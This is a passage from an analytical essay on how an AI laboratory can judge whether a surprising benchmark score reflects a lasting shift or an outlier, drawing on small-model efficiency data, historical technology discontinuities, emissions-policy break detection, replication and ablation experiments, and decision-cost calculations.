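Amodei expected that, for a while, several companies would be able to build good reasoning models, and the field has since become crowded. In the October 2026 comparison, DeepSeek's best open model scored 39, behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot. This result is better explained by progress across many developers than by a lasting advantage for DeepSeek. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek's published methods sped up everyone's progress.

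### Would a new regime show up in small models?

Efficiency estimates are so uncertain that only an extreme result would be evidence of a new regime. At MIRI's upper estimate of a 200-fold improvement a year, a tenfold saving takes about five months, so it would fall outside the estimated range only if it took less time.

Even a very fast drop in the compute needed to reach a given score may only mean that the earlier model used more than it needed. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to pass 45 points. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same level with far less estimated compute, and algorithms are unlikely to have improved that much in a week.

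A formal search for faster progress has a similar problem. Epoch AI built a detector that fits a line with one bend to the scores of leading models and raises an alarm if growth at least doubles. In artificial data, it usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the data sets where nothing had changed. A detector for training efficiency would have even less data, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

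Small models may also be a poor guide to which changes matter, since the most important ones may barely improve them. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so on very small models it would have looked like a modest improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A technique that works very well in a small model may therefore do little for a large one.

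Many small models also depend on large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch leaves known distilled models out of its main estimate, while MIRI includes them, reasoning that developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice is useful for estimating how soon others can catch up, but a laboratory that hopes to repeat a gain from distillation will need a better teacher each time.

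### The small models of late 2026

By 2026, reports of small models matching large ones had become routine. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* says that Qwen3.5-9B beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model 13 times its size, on many language tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) claims that the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small performs comparably to the company's 975-billion-parameter Inkling. If small models keep beating expectations, the expectations are probably based on too slow a rate of improvement.

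The investor Tunguz reports in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point more than the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Qwen3.8-27B is about 28 times smaller and came out two months later. Under the densing law, a reduction in size that large would take 16 months.

Most of the surprise disappears if we count active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, instead of total parameters. Qwen3.8 uses all 27 billion of its parameters. GLM-5.3, a later model with the same total size as GLM-5.2, uses 40 billion. If GLM-5.2 used about as many, it had only 1.5 times as many active parameters as Qwen3.8, which is the ratio the densing law predicts for two months. Qwen3.8 also produced 160 million tokens during the test, compared with a median of 43 million for models in its class,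 so part of its score came from longer reasoning. Overall, it saved a lot of memory but much less computing.

The most recent case is MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026), published on 2 December, gives it 11 points, against 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. These scores are not comparable with Qwen3.8's 52, which came from an older version of the index.

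MiniCPM5 has 91% fewer active parameters than Muse Glimmer but only 50% fewer total parameters. Under the densing law, the first reduction would take about 11 months and the second about 3. Longer answers are unlikely to explain MiniCPM5's score, since it used 84,000 tokens per task, while K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, a somewhat larger model that scored 14, used 96,000. Artificial Analysis also rates knowledge as a relative strength of MiniCPM5, but the knowledge test penalizes wrong answers, so a model can score higher by guessing less as well as by knowing more.

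K2 Horizon's score suggests that another developer besides OpenBMB can get this much performance from so few active parameters, which favours ordinary progress as the explanation. But MiniCPM5 is the latest observation in its series, and no successor or test on fresh questions has yet shown whether its lead over Muse Glimmer will last.

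## What evidence beyond the series can settle the question, and what should be done meanwhile?

After one surprising score, the laboratory needs to estimate the probability that the change will last, but it cannot do so from that score alone. One source of evidence is the history of other technologies, for which later observations already exist.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know how often progress in other fields had been abrupt. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the heights of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. It expresses each jump in years of earlier progress:

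size of jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier growth per year) − years since the last value

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

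They found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, which occurred in 12 of the trends (32%). On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

Most of the 88 jumps depended on the choice of base model, as false steps do in a saturation search. For example, the size of British warships shows many jumps between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date.

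AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies, or 24%.

### How often the jumps lasted

The laboratory has already seen a surprising result, so it needs to know what share of past jumps lasted. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) comes closest to an answer. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. She concluded that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

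In 14 of the 15 trends with a growth change, a growth change came with a jump. But a forecaster needs to know the share of jumps that came with a growth change. The totals imply only that at least 14 of the 88 jumps did, or 16%. Neither figure counts jumps that permanently raised the level without changing growth.

In individual cases, faster progress followed some sudden jumps but not others. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconduction (electrical conduction without resistance) to over 90 kelvins. It belonged to a family of materials that researchers had only begun to explore. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, and it then began rising by 5.7 kelvins a year. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger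 one.

The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record Grace knew of was about one mile. To reach that height, the German army accepted a small payload and poor accuracy. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. Like the tiny networks that do well only on ARC puzzles, it was exceptional on one measure because its designers accepted worse performance on others.

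### From a base rate to a probability

If the laboratory finds that one in ten of its past surprises lasted, its prior odds of a location shift against an outlier are 1 to 9. Multiplying these by the odds calculated earlier from two successive scores gives the updated odds of a shift.

| Two scores, and what the laboratory knows | Odds from the scores | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| +8, +8; trend and σ known | 2,100 to 1 | 99.6% |
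| +8, +8; both estimated from 40 scores | 390 to 1 | 98% |
| +8, +8; both estimated from ten scores | 34 to 1 | 79% |
| +4, +4; trend and σ known | 5.2 to 1 | 37% |
| +4, +4; both estimated from ten scores | 3.0 to 1 | 25% |

The prior hardly matters with two scores of +8 and a well-known trend. Even at prior odds of 1 to 99, the probability of a shift would be about 95%. The prior matters a great deal with two scores of +4, because lowering the odds to 1 to 99 reduces the probability from 37% to 5%.

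The 1 to 9 is an assumption, and the technology studies are a poor basis for replacing it. Only two of AI Impacts' trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. Chess programs were at most about four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made important progress in image recognition, was a few years ahead of a trend with two years of earlier data.

A ten-year threshold is also too coarse for such a fast-moving field. OpenAI's o1-mini came at the start of much faster growth, but its jump equaled only about two years of earlier progress, so AI Impacts would not have recorded it. And many of the 38 trends are record series, which cannot fall after a one-off breakthrough.

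The answer also depends on which trends count as similar. AI Impacts found jumps in 13 of 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, but in only two of six trends that measured how well a product did its main job. A benchmark score could belong to either group. The laboratory's own history is a better guide if the laboratory recorded past surprises before knowing how they turned out.

### Looking for the same change elsewhere

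The laboratory can also look at other series without waiting for its next score. If a new method works, the gain should appear on other tests and, once other laboratories adopt the method, in their models too. A one-off gain should not appear in either place.

| | Gain on one test | Gain on many tests |
|---|---|---|
| **One laboratory** | Lucky run, leaked questions or a narrow skill | A better method that others lack, or a fault in how the laboratory tests |
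| **Many laboratories** | A change in the test, leaked questions or a shared narrow skill | A change across the field |

The evidence in the bottom row takes time to collect. The absence of a gain elsewhere is evidence against a shift only if someone else has tried the same approach, and none of the 20 models released between o1-mini and o1 used it.

Several series can replace several dates. If four other laboratories use the method and their scores have independent noise of 2 points, the average of the four has a standard error of 1 point, the same as the average of four successive scores from one laboratory. But the errors may be related, for example if all four trained on the same leaked questions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of m scores is

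σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With a correlation of 0.5, four scores are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and no number of laboratories can be worth more than two.

Sometimes a jump in one series can be predicted from another. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Aircraft speeds had been rising for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until aircraft had the range to cross it. Grace points out that people tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when missiles reached intercontinental range. A laboratory might likewise find that a skill had been improving steadily over several models before it was good enough to affect the benchmark score.

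### A worked case: road emissions in Europe

Researchers have applied saturation to panels to find out which climate policies work. A panel is a set of series that cover the same dates, such as the yearly emissions of several countries. In *Attributing agnostically detected large reductions in road CO2 emissions to policy mixes*, Koch, Naumann and colleagues (2022) searched for lasting falls in road transport emissions without giving the program any information about policies, and then looked for the causes.

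Their model for country i in year t is

log(CO₂)_i,t = α_i + φ_t + Σ_s τ_i,s S_i,s,t + controls + ε_i,t

Here α_i is country i's own level and φ_t is an effect that all countries share in year t. The step indicator S_i,s,t equals 1 for country i from year s onwards, and τ_i,s is the size of the shift. The controls are population and national income. Fifteen countries between 1995 and 2018 gave 345 candidate steps, which the program searched in blocks.

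The search compares each country with the others and with the emissions expected from its own economy. Greek emissions appear to drop around 2009, but the search found no break because they fell in line with income during the debt crisis. For AI models, training compute could be used as income is here. A high score from a model with ten times the usual compute might then need no step to explain it.

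Koch and colleagues ran six searches, using two groups of countries and three significance levels. They found ten lasting reductions, in seven countries, of between 8% and 26%. Some are more convincing than others. At the 5% level, a search of 345 candidates should keep about 17 false steps even if no real step occurred, and about half of those would be reductions. At the 0.1% level, it should keep about 0.3. Six of the ten reductions passed at 0.1%, while those in Denmark and Portugal appeared in only one of the six searches, at 5%. When the researchers gave each country its own time trend, two Swedish breaks disappeared, which suggests a gradual decline there.

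Koch and colleagues then searched policy databases for measures introduced around each break. They linked all ten breaks to at least one tax or charge that made driving more expensive, and eight of them also to emissions-based vehicle taxes or subsidies for cleaner cars. They then listed the carbon taxes that countries had introduced or raised and checked whether the search for breaks had detected them. It had detected all but two of those changes. It missed many smaller rises in fuel tax, so it probably also misses other policies with modest effects.

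The second stage is weaker than the first. The break in Portugal dates from 2011, give or take four years, and five measures between 2007 and 2015 could explain it. With windows that wide, a researcher can almost always find some policy that fits. The search is also limited to the kinds of policy that someone has recorded in a database, and Koch and colleagues say their database contained hardly any public transport policies.

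Konrad and colleagues reran the analysis of the fifteen countries with their Bayesian method. They confirmed the main breaks and found further reductions in several countries, including France, Italy and the Netherlands. They could not identify a major reform behind two of these reductions, in Sweden and Denmark, and pointed instead to gradual tightening of existing measures. They avoided strong causal claims because ruling out every other cause is hard.

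Felix Pretis and Moritz Schwarz, two of Koch's co-authors, tested the method on a case where the answer was already known. When they applied it to income per head in Spain's regions, it detected the economic damage from terrorism by the Basque group ETA without prior information about the attacks. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues later applied the approach globally in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024) and identified 63 successful interventions.

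For a panel of AI laboratories, this design would need joint steps, which are steps that all the series share, in place of the shared yearly effect φ_t. The yearly effect absorbs anything that happens to every country at once, so the search cannot find a shift common to all of them. If every laboratory adopted a better method in the same year, the search would miss it. R-universe's *getspanel*, the documentation for software that runs these searches, lists joint steps as a separate option. They work only without the shared yearly effects.

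Partial adoption causes a subtler error. Koch and colleagues note that if the comparison countries also cut their emissions a little, the estimated effects are too small. Similarly, the faster rivals copy a method, the smaller its inventor's measured advantage will be.

### Repeating the result, changing the questions, removing the parts

Experiments are a laboratory's best evidence about a surprising score, because they let it come close to rerunning the past without a particular change. A government that wants to know what its fuel tax did can't rerun the 2000s without the tax.

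The cheapest experiment is to train the small model again with a different random seed. If the new score is back on the old trend, the first run was probably lucky. If it is again 8 points above the trend, luck is very unlikely, but the second run will have repeated any fault in the laboratory's data or scoring. A replication by another team, with its own code and training data, removes faults peculiar to the first laboratory, but not faults that both teams share, such as test questions that are widely available online.

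Fresh questions, like those people wrote to test Microsoft's Phi models, deal with that problem. But if they are the same kind as the old ones, they cannot show whether the skill extends to other tasks.

Ablation means removing one component at a time and measuring how much of the gain disappears. Researchers did this, in effect, when they trained Qwen on random rewards and when they removed the two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Of all the experiments, ablation is the most useful for predicting future results, because it shows which components produced the gain, and a laboratory can reuse those in its next model.

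| Experiment | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds | A lucky training run | Leaked questions, scoring faults |
| Replication by another team | Faults peculiar to one laboratory | Faults that both teams share |
| Fresh questions | Leaked questions | A skill confined to one kind of task |
| Other tests | A gain confined to one test | Which component caused the gain |
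| Ablation | A wrong account of the cause | Whether the cause works in larger models |

One practical difficulty with ablation is noise. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so comparing one run with a component to one without it will often mislead about a component worth 4 points. With four runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points, and the average t-statistic for that component is 2.8.

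Components can also substitute for each other. Suppose a new data filter and a new training schedule would each produce the whole 8-point gain alone. Removing either one then changes nothing, and an analyst who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would reveal this, but ten components have 1,024 combinations. Adding the components to the old recipe one at a time, as well as removing them from the new one, takes far fewer tests.

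### Ignore, replicate or redirect?

Meanwhile the laboratory has to do something. Konrad and colleagues derive a simple rule for whether to declare a break. If a false alarm costs c₁ and a missed break costs c₀, an analyst should declare one when its probability exceeds

c₁/(c₀ + c₁)

Suppose redirecting the research programme towards the new method would waste 30 researcher-months if the score was an outlier, and ignoring a real shift would waste 60. Redirecting is then worthwhile only if the probability of a real shift is above 30/90, or 33%. At prior odds of 1 to 9, that probability is 10%, so the laboratory should not redirect.

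It can also pay for one more observation first. Suppose a replication costs 3 researcher-months, including the cost of the delay, and gives one new independent score. With a 10% prior, the laboratory should then redirect only if the new score is at least 4.6 points above the old trend. It would miss 11% of real shifts and pursue about 1% of outliers. The expected cost of those mistakes is

0.10 × 0.11 × 60 + 0.90 × 0.011 × 30 ≈ 1.0 researcher-month

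Adding the price of the replication gives 4.0, compared with 6 for ignoring the surprise and 27 for redirecting at once.

| Probability of a shift | Ignore | Redirect now | Replicate, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **1.2** | 29.4 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 27.0 | **4.0** |
| 33% | 20.0 | 20.0 | **4.9** |
| 50% | 30.0 | 15.0 | **5.2** |
| 90% | 54.0 | **3.0** | 4.3 |

*Expected cost in researcher-months after an 8-point surprise, with the lowest in bold. Calculated with the earlier forecasts of the next score, for a known trend and noise of 2 points.*

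Replicating is the best choice for any probability between about 6% and 85%, so the laboratory does not need a precise prior. Estimates of 10% and 50% lead to the same next step, although they would lead to different conclusions about the score itself.

The advantage depends on how informative the new score can be. After a 4-point surprise, the forecasts for an outlier and a shift overlap so much that a replication is worth only about 2.4 researcher-months at a 10% prior, compared with 5.0 after an 8-point surprise. If the replication would take 3 researcher-months, the laboratory should skip it after the smaller surprise and wait for the next model it was going to train anyway. If replicating would also delay the laboratory long enough for a rival to take the lead, the resulting loss could exceed anything the replication saves.

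A replication can also fail to distinguish a real shift from leaked test questions. Suppose the laboratory starts with an 80% probability that the score was an outlier, 10% that it was a real shift, and 10% that leaked questions will inflate every later score as well. A second score of +8 would nearly rule out an outlier, but it is equally likely under the other two explanations, so each would then have a probability of about 50%. A third run on the same test would add almost nothing. Given the researcher time at stake, it would be worth spending up to 15 researcher-months on a set of fresh questions that reliably separated the two.

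The laboratory can make more than one of the three choices at once. It can assign a few people to the new method while the replication runs, which reduces the time lost if the shift is real and wastes little effort if it is not.

### When a model does the judging

Some laboratories may want a language model to make such decisions, since it can read far more results than a person. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a system pairs of research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, added a tool for finding related papers, and tested the system on 1,585 pairs from papers published after the base model's training data ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time, while standard models did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, its accuracy was 63.6%.

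Testing on later papers prevents the system from remembering the answers, but most later papers continue the patterns of earlier ones. An average over all the pairs is therefore a poor measure of accuracy on results that broke with the training data. If 5% of the pairs were such results, a system that got them all wrong could still reach 77% by getting 81% of the others right. A useful test would collect the surprising results separately, including those that later failed to replicate, and report accuracy on each group.

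A judge has to learn from surprises without knowing which will last. A running average can stand in for a learned judge, though a language model is far more complicated. Suppose the average includes 40 results at the old level and gives every result equal weight. One 8-point outlier raises the next forecast by only 0.2 points. But after a real shift of 8 points, eight results at the new level raise the forecast by only 1.3 points, leaving it almost 7 points too low.

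If the judge instead gives the latest result a weight of 30% and scales down the weights of all older results to match, the forecast rises by 7.5 points after the same eight results. But a single outlier then raises the next forecast by 2.4 points. No fixed weight works well for both outliers and lasting changes, because the right weight depends on which of the two the surprise was.

A judge that also chooses the experiments affects what it will learn next. If it treats an outlier as a rule, it will recommend more work on the same method. That work will use up laboratory resources, but the disappointing results will eventually correct the mistake. If the judge dismisses a real shift, it will rank the new method low and nobody will try it, so there will be no results to correct the mistake.

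That protection against false rules is weaker for a judge trained only on published papers. Researchers publish surprising successes more readily than failed attempts to repeat them, so the training data may include the outlier but not the correction. A laboratory can add its own failed runs to the data and mark each result as replicated or not. It can also reserve part of its budget for ideas that the judge ranks low. Most of those experiments will fail, but without them the laboratory could not find out which ideas the judge had wrongly ranked low.
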